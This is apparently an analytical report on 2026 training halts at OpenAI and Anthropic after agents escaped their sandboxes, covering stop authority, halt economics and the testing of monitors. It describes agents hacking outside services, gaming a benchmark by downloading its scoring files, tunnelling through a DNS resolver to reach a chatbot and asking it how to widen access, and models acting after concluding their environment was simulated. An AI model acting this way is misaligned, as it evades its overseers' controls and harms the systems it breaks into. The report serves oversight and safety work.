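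Before a restart, engineers can act on these figures by withdrawing tasks that no model has solved, limiting how long an agent may keep trying, and rewarding it for reporting that a task is broken. OpenAI is now expanding the use of graders that give credit for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If agents get no reward for giving up, they will have as much reason to look for workarounds after the restart as they had before it.

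## The training pauses of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic carried out five halts that affected the training of their strongest models. News reports called most of them training pauses, but the halts differed in what stopped, what kept running and what the company did before restarting.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Work before restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
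| OpenAI, from about 20 July | Hugging Face intrusion | Frontier models in research clusters, if a run could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet | Runs without such tools | Varied by workload | Stronger isolation, one workload at a time |
| OpenAI, disclosed 18 August | The intrusion and early evidence about Astra | RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Two weeks | Hardened environments, wider monitoring |
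| OpenAI, until 28 August | The same | The largest planned RL run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Start date not public | Tests of behaviour and safeguards, more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Break-ins during evaluations | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Lower-risk environments | Several weeks, longer for some | A blocking classifier, manual review of some environments |
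| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | One run, then all training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | At most 11 days | Closing the gap, further attacks on its own defences |

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's first halt covered inference, which RL training requires because workers produce episodes by running the model. When OpenAI suspended its frontier models wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools, it therefore also stopped any RL that depended on those abilities. OpenAI says only that the suspension began immediately after the incident. It probably began on 20 July, when responders connected the intrusion to the company's own agents.

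Fortune reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. If OpenAI had halted only the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, it would have been assuming that it already knew how far the problem went.

OpenAI lifted this suspension gradually. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to environments that met the new security standard.

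OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to those environments first. This order is sensible because a laboratory that stops everything also stops the research it needs to restart. It also carries some risk, since alignment researchers often have to run the same dangerous models with the same tools.

The two-week pause in RL instead applied to the latest models intended for deployment, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. The intrusion had come from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the pause extended beyond the kind of run where the problem had started.

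OpenAI's post of 18 August described the pause in the past tense, but tbreak, a technology site drawing on a BBC report, wrote that OpenAI "is pausing" the training. If the two-week pause had ended by 18 August, it began no later than 4 August. OpenAI concluded only on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking ability, so that conclusion cannot have prompted the pause, although earlier evidence about Astra may have. OpenAI appears to have paused training before the Critical threshold in its framework came into play.

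According to tbreak, the academic Gina Neff called the announcement "safety by press release". This is a fair complaint about the lack of proof, because outsiders heard of the pause too late to observe it. It is less fair about the substance, because OpenAI admitted in the same post that its monitoring had not covered all runs with tools, and listed specific changes that it would be embarrassed to have skipped if another model escaped.

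The largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. The word "planned" suggests that the run had not begun. If so, the hold tested OpenAI's willingness to delay a run but not its ability to stop one in progress.

In the meantime, OpenAI used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Small runs can reveal common problems but are much less likely to reveal rare ones. If a dangerous behaviour occurs once in 100,000 episodes, a test run of 10,000 episodes has only about a 10 per cent chance of showing it, while a full run of ten million episodes would contain about a hundred cases. A clean result from small runs is therefore a reason to start the large run, but with close monitoring throughout.

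That summer OpenAI also paused internal access to its long-running model, which kept employees from using it but did not stop training.

### Anthropic's riskier environments

Anthropic's pause also followed break-ins, but none happened in training. On 30 July the company reported three cases in which Claude models entered real computer systems during evaluations run by a third party. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so better isolation alone would not have prevented this case.

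Anthropic first paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then suspended the higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models. This was reasonable because a model that attacks outside systems to solve an evaluation may do the same in a training task, where a successful attack can also earn reward.

Anthropic brought the RL environments back in stages, because each had to meet its own condition, such as a manual review or an updated classifier. It could therefore restart most of its training without having to declare all of it safe.

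It is hard to tell how much training this pause affected, because Anthropic gives neither the share of training paused nor exact dates. The company describes the pause as covering higher-risk environments, but then reports that "the majority of RL has resumed", which suggests that the pause may have interrupted much more than a few hacking tasks.

Anthropic published far more precise conditions for the evaluations than for the training. Before a cyber evaluation, outside testers should confirm that the sandbox has no route to the internet and that the task can be solved. They should also tell the model to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds, under close human supervision and without internet access.

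Anthropic asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts rather than "You do not have internet access". Statements of the second kind were false in the July incidents. A model told this can explain away signs of a real network as part of the simulation, whereas an instruction not to access the internet still applies if the network turns out to be real.

Several of these checks would work equally well for RL environments, particularly the check that tasks are solvable. Anthropic said it intended to extend the guidance beyond evaluations.

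### The September escape

OpenAI's next halt came 23 days after it released its largest run. On 20 September, an agent reached an outside chatbot. Its task was to find information about the author of a blog post, using biographical details and a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes what followed, based on OpenAI's incident report.

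The search tool returned unrelated results, so the agent wrote code to query other search engines, but the queries failed. It then guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a public test of how well agents find obscure information. It downloaded the test's questions and scoring script from OpenAI's offline copy of the web and searched them for the answer. The agent was already looking for a shortcut before it touched the network boundary.

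When that failed too, the agent found that the environment's DNS resolver, which looks up network addresses, could reach the public internet. It used a feature of a public domain service to forward questions to a chatbot. It got an answer to its test question about France only after it raised its waiting time from 6 to 19 seconds.

Fourteen of the 18 questions it sent next contained clues from the task. The other four were about how to search the web, fetch websites or use a public tunnel through DNS. These four are the most worrying part of the episode, because a working answer could have turned a slow exchange of short messages into general internet access.

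The monitoring worked, but the run continued for about two hours longer than OpenAI's 30-minute rule allows for a severe alert. Business Today reports that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it was raised, so staff were looking at the problem within about 18 minutes of the breach.

OpenAI says the failure of the automatic stop led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. Automating halts can create this risk because staff who expect software to stop the run in any serious case may assume a case is not serious if the run continues. They need a separate signal that shows whether the run continued because it did not meet the software's criteria for halting or because the halt failed.

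By November, OpenAI had described a system that automatically stops work when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The automatic stop had failed in this same situation in September.

News reports disagree about the date of the escape. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a short Reuters item by Singh, gives 2 September, while TechSpot and Business Standard's account of OpenAI's incident report give 20 September. The length of the pause supports the later date. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's post of 23 October as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. A pause that began on 2 September would have lasted 29 days, so the Reuters date is probably missing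 a zero.

### From one run to all of them

OpenAI stopped the affected run first and only later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The wider pause therefore lasted at most eleven days, and may have been several days shorter.

OpenAI's safety case for the training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitors detected this one, but the first assumption was false. The halt was widened because the safety argument for any other run that relied on the same network controls had also failed, even though none of the agents in those runs had done anything wrong.

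A laboratory can use a written safety case to decide which runs to halt, provided the case records which controls each run depends on. Suppose a laboratory has twelve runs, eight of which depend on the same DNS filter. If an agent gets past the filter, the laboratory can stop those eight and let the other four continue. Without that record, it would have to stop all twelve or guess which ones were affected.

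OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". This was the strictest response to any of the year's training incidents. Further training might have removed the tendency, since the updates were not rewarding the escape, but a penalty can also teach a model to hide the behaviour. The decision may have been easier because this was a research model, as a laboratory would find it harder to abandon a model that its next product depended on.

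### What changed before each restart

In August, OpenAI set a security standard that should have prevented the September escape. OpenAI wanted to isolate higher-risk work so that one compromised workload or service alone could not give a model access to the internet. In September, the agent did not have to compromise anything because a resolver that OpenAI ran was already connected to the internet.

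OpenAI had said only that it had started to implement the standard, but by then it had restarted a great deal of training, including its largest planned run. The August pauses led to real improvements, particularly in monitoring, but they ended before OpenAI had found a basic hole in the network boundary.

The conditions for the October restart were clearer. OpenAI would first confirm that it had closed the DNS gap and attack its own system again to look for other gaps. It also added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the escape, and restricted DNS queries to an approved list.

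The second condition mattered more. OpenAI's testing agents found weaknesses that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. If the company had repaired only the DNS gap and resumed training the next day, models in training could have used these other weaknesses instead. A laboratory that investigates only the route an agent took may not discover other routes until later incidents.

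OpenAI also now keeps frontier training off the live internet until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it did not explain what those safeguards would look like. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement of 23 October, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by The Vanguard USA.

The restart conditions for most of these halts were too vague. A reader, or an employee under pressure to restart, cannot tell from "more evidence of alignment" what result would have kept a run on hold. The DNS condition was much better, because an engineer can attempt the forbidden connection and see whether it fails.

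OpenAI began to address this during the September pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It treats a full safety case as a goal the company has not yet reached. Training resumed three days later, so the October restart is unlikely to have fully met that goal.

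The guidelines include some conditions that people could check. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. Developers should also test every service that a model can access, including the stored web pages, and connect high-priority alerts to an automatic pause. The guidelines cover RL but not later use of a model inside or outside the company.

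### Stops by the company's own choice

The halts show that a leading laboratory can stop a large part of its training and start again. The two-week pause and the September pause together kept OpenAI's RL on its strongest models idle for up to 25 of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October, or about a third, not counting delays from the July suspension. An executive at a comparable company would therefore struggle to argue that a pause of a week or two is impossible.

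It is much less clear whether a laboratory would stop for longer, or on weaker evidence. All five halts followed break-ins or an escape, though preliminary evidence about Astra also played a part in August. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run in November is the best counterexample, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Its freeze on environment changes in April was also preventive, but did not stop training. OpenAI now lists pausing internal training among its ordinary means of pacing development, alongside holding back a release. If OpenAI means this, some later pauses should begin with a worrying test result rather than a breach.

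In each case the company itself decided when to stop, how much to stop and when it had done enough to restart. It also supplied nearly all the public evidence. OpenAI announced the September pause while it was under way, but published its fuller account of the repairs on 23 October, more than three weeks after training resumed and too late for criticism to influence the restart.

The outside groups METR and Redwood Research studied the July agents at OpenAI, and Anthropic planned an independent review of its own incidents with METR. These reviews concerned what had gone wrong. Neither OpenAI's post of 18 August nor Anthropic's of 31 August mentions needing an outsider's agreement to resume training.

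The October restart came closest to having an outside check, but METR and Redwood Research published their pilot review on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed. The Straits Times reports that the two groups had still not verified OpenAI's repairs.

The record also comes from only two companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have paused training in 2026 without announcing it. Google, at least, has had reason to consider a pause, since Engadget names it alongside OpenAI and Anthropic in a series of reports about misbehaving models.

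## Who may stop a run, and what it costs them

When the automatic stop failed during OpenAI's September escape, someone had to decide to end an expensive run by hand. Responders need to know that they have the authority to do this and that a false alarm won't damage their careers. Laboratories have published much more about who approves a model's release than about who may stop a training run.

### When a halt is worth its price

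Let *p* be the probability that an alert reflects a real danger, *S* the cost of a needless halt, and *H* the harm that a halt would avert. If the laboratory lets the run continue, its expected loss is *pH*. If it stops the run, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*S*, because the halt is needless only when the danger is not real. Stopping is therefore the better choice when

p > S / (S + H)

Suppose a needless halt costs $5 million in idle chips and delayed work, and a justified one averts $500 million of harm. Halting is then worthwhile if the probability that it is justified exceeds 5/505, or about 1 per cent.

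Most halts under this rule will turn out to be unnecessary. At the threshold, 99 of every 100 halts are unnecessary and together cost $495 million, while the remaining one prevents a $500 million loss. A responder who has halted twenty runs without finding a real incident may have judged every case correctly. If each alert had a 1 per cent chance of being real, twenty alerts in a row would all be false 82 per cent of the time.

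*H* is the hardest number to estimate, and it includes only harm that the halt can still prevent. If agents have already copied a company's files, stopping them prevents less harm. With *H* at $50 million, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent.

The threshold also depends on the length of the halt. A one-hour pause might cost $100,000, and if the $500 million of harm could happen within that hour, a probability of harm above 0.02 per cent is enough to justify the pause. A laboratory can therefore let the person on call order a short pause on slight evidence and leave decisions about long ones to senior staff.

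Nobody can tell a probability of 0.5 per cent from one of 2 per cent in the middle of the night, so the laboratory should calculate in advance whether each type of alert justifies stopping the run. If more than about one in a hundred alerts of a given type have proved real, the standing order should be to stop. New types of alert have no record, so their default has to depend on how much harm they could signal.

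### Why the person on call waits

The responder pays neither the $5 million nor the $500 million herself. If she halts a run needlessly, colleagues who lost a night's training will know by morning that she did it, but if she lets it continue and something goes wrong, she shares the blame with whoever built the sandbox, designed the task or saw the same alert.

Suppose a needless halt does 10 points of harm to the person deciding whether to stop a run, and a missed incident does her 30. She is then better off stopping the run only if the chance of a real incident is above 10/40, or 25 per cent. If an alert has a 5 per cent chance of being real, she will let the run continue, although the company's expected loss is $25 million if it continues and only $4.75 million if it stops.

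Cutting the penalty for a needless halt from 10 points to 0.3 would bring her threshold down to 1 per cent. In practice, this means that junior staff may halt a run before explaining why, and nobody counts an honest false alarm against them, including in promotion decisions. Punishing missed incidents more harshly is a poor remedy, because the penalty would have to rise from 30 points to 990 to have the same effect, and people who face penalties of that size tend to conceal their mistakes. If one kind of alert keeps causing needless halts, engineers should repair the monitor.

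The person on call also has to know that the decision is hers. When OpenAI pages three teams about a severe alert, each may wait for another to act. A rota should name one person for each hour to make the decision when the teams disagree or don't answer. Keeping one desk staffed for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so three teams need about 13 people, not counting holiday cover. Letting people sleep until a pager wakes them takes fewer staff but adds delay.

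A pause also needs investigators, or the laboratory will have no clear point at which to end it. In November, Anthropic moved dozens of employees from teams developing new models to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. These employees know the systems well, but a laboratory that has to reassign them during an incident will start its investigation late.

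Monitoring needs its own supply of chips. If it shares an allotment with the training run, a team behind schedule will be tempted to speed up training by taking chips from monitoring. Someone outside the team should set the monitoring budget before the run begins.

The responder should also report to someone other than the run's owner, because the company judges the owner partly on finishing the run. If the owner writes the responder's performance review, her threshold will return to 25 per cent, whatever the written policy. Restarting a run should also require agreement from someone outside the team. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that, after the Hugging Face intrusion, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers could not proceed with their workloads until the runs met the new requirements,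 however long that took.

At OpenAI, a researcher can order a stop through Control Room, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes. The company has not published how often anyone has done so or how many stops followed false alarms. With a threshold near 1 per cent, a long record without a needless halt would suggest that staff wait too long.

### Cars, aircraft carriers and a space shuttle

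For decades, other industries have let junior staff stop expensive work. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which lights a signal and brings a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station, then stops unless the leader has cleared the problem.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same default, but Toyota's grace period is safer. A badly fitted part does no further damage while the team leader walks over, whereas an agent keeps issuing commands. The worker also knows what a correctly fitted part looks like, while a responder may be looking at behaviour nobody has seen before.

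The larger difference is that workers pull the cord often enough for it to become routine, while a serious alert in a training run may come once in several months. Responders would have to rehearse to gain the same ease. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gave safety drills a lower priority and shifted attention to continuously attacking and assessing safeguards. That approach tests the software thoroughly, but it doesn't test whether a tired engineer will use her authority to stop a run against a senior researcher's wishes.

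Sailors on an aircraft carrier's flight deck have something closer to the authority a responder needs. In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied flight operations at sea, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. They found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck could suspend flights without asking a superior, and would not be punished for being wrong. Researchers call carriers, air traffic control and well-run nuclear plants high-reliability organisations because they do dangerous work for years with very few disasters.

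This is good evidence that an organisation can give junior people the power to stop work and still get its work done. It is weaker evidence that this power improves safety, because the researchers chose organisations with good records, and careless ones may have had similar rules. Carrier crews also repeat the same operations with equipment whose faults they know, whereas a laboratory constantly changes its models, tasks and tools. Its responders therefore have less experience to draw on and more reason to stop when they are unsure.

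The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows how an organisation can get used to a warning. Hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, and seven astronauts died. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber rings that sealed such joints. They studied it, found reasons to consider it tolerable and cleared the next flight. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers followed the rules at each step, and the amount of damage they considered acceptable grew a little each time.

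The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in the cold. After NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers, who later testified that they had felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a similar burden of proof in June 2026.

The discussion that evening also focused on flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The full record showed the link between cold and damage much more clearly, since all four of the coldest launches had produced damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. A laboratory that studies only the episodes its monitors flag can make the same mistake. It may need to compare them with unflagged episodes to learn, for instance, that agents mostly misbehave on tasks they can't solve.

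The events at OpenAI that summer only partly fit the pattern of normalised deviance. Staff saw agents exchanging forbidden messages in May and again in June, and the work went on. But NASA's engineers knew about the damaged seals and formally accepted the risk, whereas the OpenAI leaders who handled the July break-in had never heard of the agents' message board. Another of Vaughan's terms, structural secrecy, fits OpenAI better. It describes how a division of labour can keep information from the people who decide.

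A laboratory can counter normalised deviance by setting its limits before a run and forbidding anyone to relax them while the run is under way. It needs a different remedy for structural secrecy, which is a shared record of incidents that a responder can search before clearing an alert.

### Who decides on paper

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns the main decisions to three parties. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without waiting for the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can reverse the decision.

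The chief executive or his delegate also appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms. The people most likely to recommend a costly stop therefore owe their positions to the person who would have to accept it. The board committee is more independent, but it is set up to review decisions and can hardly respond to an alert within minutes.

For models at the Critical level, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets development resume once OpenAI has written those safeguards and controls down. A stricter passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that they work, and concludes that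 the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

These provisions apply when OpenAI's tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. They do not cover how to respond to a less capable model that is breaking into a server. The nearest provision is a fast track for urgent risks, under which the advisory group speeds up its review and its chair works with company leadership on an immediate response. The fast track sets no deadline and gives nobody below the leadership the power to stop a run. Employees can report suspected violations of the policy, but a report starts an investigation and does not stop the run.

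OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, comes somewhat closer. It describes an incident response plan that employees can trigger by raising a concern. Teams then investigate the incident and contain it if necessary. But the framework contains no rule for halting a run in progress, and its risk assessments cover models OpenAI has deployed, which leaves out research models like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

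The clearest grant of authority is the instruction to the paged teams, which OpenAI announced in a blog post in August. OpenAI should write this instruction into the framework, because a company can change a practice described in a blog post more easily than a framework with its own amendment procedure. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI has since required every research job in which a model works as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case before it begins. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. These checks are useful opportunities to refuse permission, but whoever is on call must still deal with an agent that misbehaves between them.

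Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original 2023 version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

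Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It turned the list of necessary protections into recommendations for the whole industry and committed itself to publishing safety goals and reports on the risks of its models. In April it added that it remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). This is much weaker than a promise, because any company already has that freedom.

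Anthropic also expanded its channels for reporting violations and its policy against retaliation, and gave employees an informal way to ask whether something might be a violation. It allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it, to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These measures protect people who speak up and keep the trustees better informed, but they don't specify who may stop a run that is misbehaving.

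Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its third version of September 2025, centers on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. Once a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it, and in some cases before using it widely inside the company. In the first version, from 2024, Google DeepMind said it might pause development if a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready. Here too, senior bodies make the decision using test results, and the framework does not cover a responder dealing with an agent that is running out of control on the network.

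The gap is common across the industry. The halting conditions METR found in such policies concern capabilities, which grow over weeks, long enough for a committee to meet. But in July, OpenAI's agents were reading stored secrets within three hours of the alert.

### Whether one laboratory can stop alone

Competition can raise the threshold for stopping a run in two ways. If a halt also drives $45 million of business to rivals, *S* rises from $5 million to $50 million and the threshold from 1 per cent to 9 per cent. If a rival's model would also soon cause half the harm anyway, *H* falls to $250 million and the threshold rises to 17 per cent.

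The second adjustment is legitimate only for some dangers. A pause at one laboratory may only delay the spread of powerful hacking tools until a competitor releases its own. But if an agent is inside someone else's network, stopping it prevents whatever it would have done next, regardless of what other laboratories are training. Few customers will change suppliers because a run stopped for an afternoon. Competition is therefore a weak reason to leave an active incident alone, but a much stronger reason not to pause for several months.

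OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both include provisions about competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one. Under its framework, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its safeguards, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the rival. This is better than simply matching a competitor, but the least careful company still sets the level that everyone else has to exceed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

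Supporters of Anthropic's rewrite argue that a binding promise to pause even if others don't can make a company less safe. If a finding of danger would force the company to stop, its staff would be under pressure to find no danger. Supporters also expect a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince anyone else that they are dangerous. A pause during that period might only let less careful developers take the lead.

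The argument about pressure on staff is convincing, and it also applies to responders who clear alerts. It supports separating the people who assess the risk from those who stand to lose if a run stops, at least as much as it supports dropping the promise. Critics also point out that if Anthropic had meant the commitment to depend on other companies, it could have written that down. Outsiders now have reason to trust the next promise less.

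In November, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run to January and said it might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Its shares, which had only recently begun trading, were up 8 per cent, according to the Financial Times as cited by HuffPost Greece. This weakens the claim that a laboratory can't afford to slow down alone, though a single day's share price is thin evidence, since investors may have been reacting to other news.

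The cost also depends on what Anthropic paused, and reports differ on this. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Holding back a finished model gives up revenue immediately, while starting pretraining later delays a product that customers were not yet expecting.

### Slowing down together

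Coordination could help because every laboratory might prefer a common pause but still refuse to pause alone. Suppose a pause costs each of two laboratories $100 million in delay. If only one pauses, the other takes $400 million of business from it. Any laboratory that continues also expects $200 million of harm from its own run. The table shows the result for one laboratory, in millions of dollars.

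| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pauses | −100 | −500 |
| Laboratory continues | +200 | −200 |

Each laboratory does better financially by continuing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and lose $200 million each, when a joint pause would have cost them only $100 million each. If they agreed to pause, with a penalty of more than $300 million for breaking the agreement, a laboratory that continued while its rival paused would lose more than $100 million, which is worse than pausing too.

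An agreement to pause jointly would not attract a laboratory that expects no harm from its own run. The pause would cost it $100 million and bring nothing in return, and it would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Some developers close behind the leaders may think this way, which is the main argument for a legal requirement over a voluntary pact.

Anthropic has moved towards asking for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for it alongside his company's voluntary steps. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI, including whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. In October Anthropic had announced plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework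 by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the reasoning is that rules against releasing dangerous models may need to be joined by rules on how fast research proceeds.

Opponents of coordinated pacing have several good arguments. A pact among American companies, or an American law, does not bind developers elsewhere. Rivals who agree to limit their output may break competition law, and the leading companies could use a slowdown to protect their position against newcomers. A pause also delays any benefits from the models, including the medical research that Amodei gives as his reason for entering the field. And if chip production and research continue during a pause, training could resume with a sudden jump in capability, which would be harder to manage than steady progress.

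The strength of these objections depends on how long the slowdown lasts and what the laboratories do during it. Six weeks spent repairing network isolation leaves little time for a foreign competitor to catch up or for chips to pile up. All of the objections apply to an open-ended pause, which also needs a way to check that every participant has stopped.

Laboratories could begin with a narrower agreement on when to halt a run. Each would promise, for instance, to stop any run whose agents reach the internet without permission, and to keep it stopped until staff have found and closed the route. Companies could sign this without agreeing on how dangerous future models will be or how fast the field should move. Each halt would lose them hours or days of training, but a responder could stop a run knowing that her company's competitors had promised to do the same.

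## How a lab can show that its monitoring and its stop work

A responder with full authority to stop a run still depends on machinery she may never have used. In September, OpenAI's automatic stop failed during an escape that should have triggered it. The fault could not have been found in ordinary operation, because a stop that is never triggered looks the same whether or not it works. Laboratories therefore have to test their systems deliberately, by planting misconduct for the monitors to find and by halting runs that have nothing wrong with them.

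### Five measures

Coverage is the share of the model's activity that the monitors read. The detection rate is the share of serious episodes, among those read, that lead to an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless episodes that do. Time to detect runs from the first forbidden action to the alert. Time to stop runs from the alert until the model no longer acts or learns.

The share of serious episodes a monitor catches is its coverage multiplied by its detection rate. A monitor that reads 80 per cent of the activity and detects 95 per cent of the serious episodes in what it reads catches 76 per cent overall. Coverage can also look complete when it is measured in the wrong unit. According to Business Today, OpenAI now monitors all its frontier RL runs and evaluations, which is full coverage by workload. But an exploit like the one METR and Redwood Research found can hide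 actions inside a monitored workload, so it is safer to measure coverage by actions.

A laboratory has to report separately how long it takes to detect a problem and how long it takes to stop the run. In September, OpenAI's monitors met their 30-minute target, but the run continued for more than two hours after the alert, so a report that gave only detection times would have looked good.

### Fifty planted cases

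To plant a case, engineers insert a record of known misconduct among the real episodes and note whether and how soon an alert follows. The record can come from a past incident, a script, or a model trained to misbehave and run in a sealed sandbox. Activation classifiers are harder to test this way. Engineers can feed an old transcript through the current model to produce activations, but reading a record of misconduct may not produce the same activations as committing it. Engineers also have to keep the planted episodes out of the trainer's queue, or the model will learn from them.

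Suppose a laboratory plants 50 cases and the monitor catches all of them. If the true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this perfect score is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The largest miss rate that would still produce it at least one time in twenty is

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The laboratory can say only that, with 95 per cent confidence, its monitor misses at most about 6 per cent of such cases. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

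| Planted cases, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 6% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

In a run with ten serious episodes a day, a miss rate of 6 per cent would mean about four missed episodes each week. One miss among the 50 would raise the upper limit on the miss rate to about 9 per cent.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the cases are independent. Fifty cases might consist of ten kinds of misconduct, each in five slightly different versions. If the monitor catches either all the versions of a kind or none, the laboratory has in effect run only ten tests, and the limit rises to 26 per cent. Adding a new kind of misconduct therefore improves the test far more than adding another version of an old one. The set should also include harmless lookalikes, such as an agent scanning a machine it has permission to scan, because otherwise a monitor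 that flags everything would get a perfect score.

More tests do not help if the planted cases differ from real misconduct. When Anthropic ran its monitors on records of three of its real incidents, the new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A newer set of offline monitors, which read the chain of thought for sabotage and extreme recklessness, caught two of the incidents but missed the most worrying one, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had reasoned at length that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Planted cases in which a model openly states its plan to misbehave would not have revealed this weakness.

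Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and found that two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs. The models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is rightly cautious about using this result to predict how the models would act on a real network. OpenAI has also compared how its agents behave in safety evaluations and in production.

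### Looking for what the monitors missed

Another check uses real activity. Each month an auditor draws a random sample of dismissed alerts and gives them to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict. If staff dismissed 2,000 alerts and the second reviewer finds two real problems in a sample of 200, the best estimate is that 20 alerts were wrongly dismissed, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 70. The laboratory can still work to reduce this estimate, and the review makes careless dismissals more likely to be found.

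The auditor should also sample activity that never raised an alert. OpenAI audits current internal traffic in addition to testing its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Anthropic's review of its own incidents shows that a first search can miss some. The company started with about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The automated search that collected those transcripts had missed a set, which Anthropic discovered only while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, which was seven months old.

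Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from RL environments. A first pass checked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar severity. This result is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but it is weak evidence about misconduct that left no web address, because the first pass would have discarded those transcripts.

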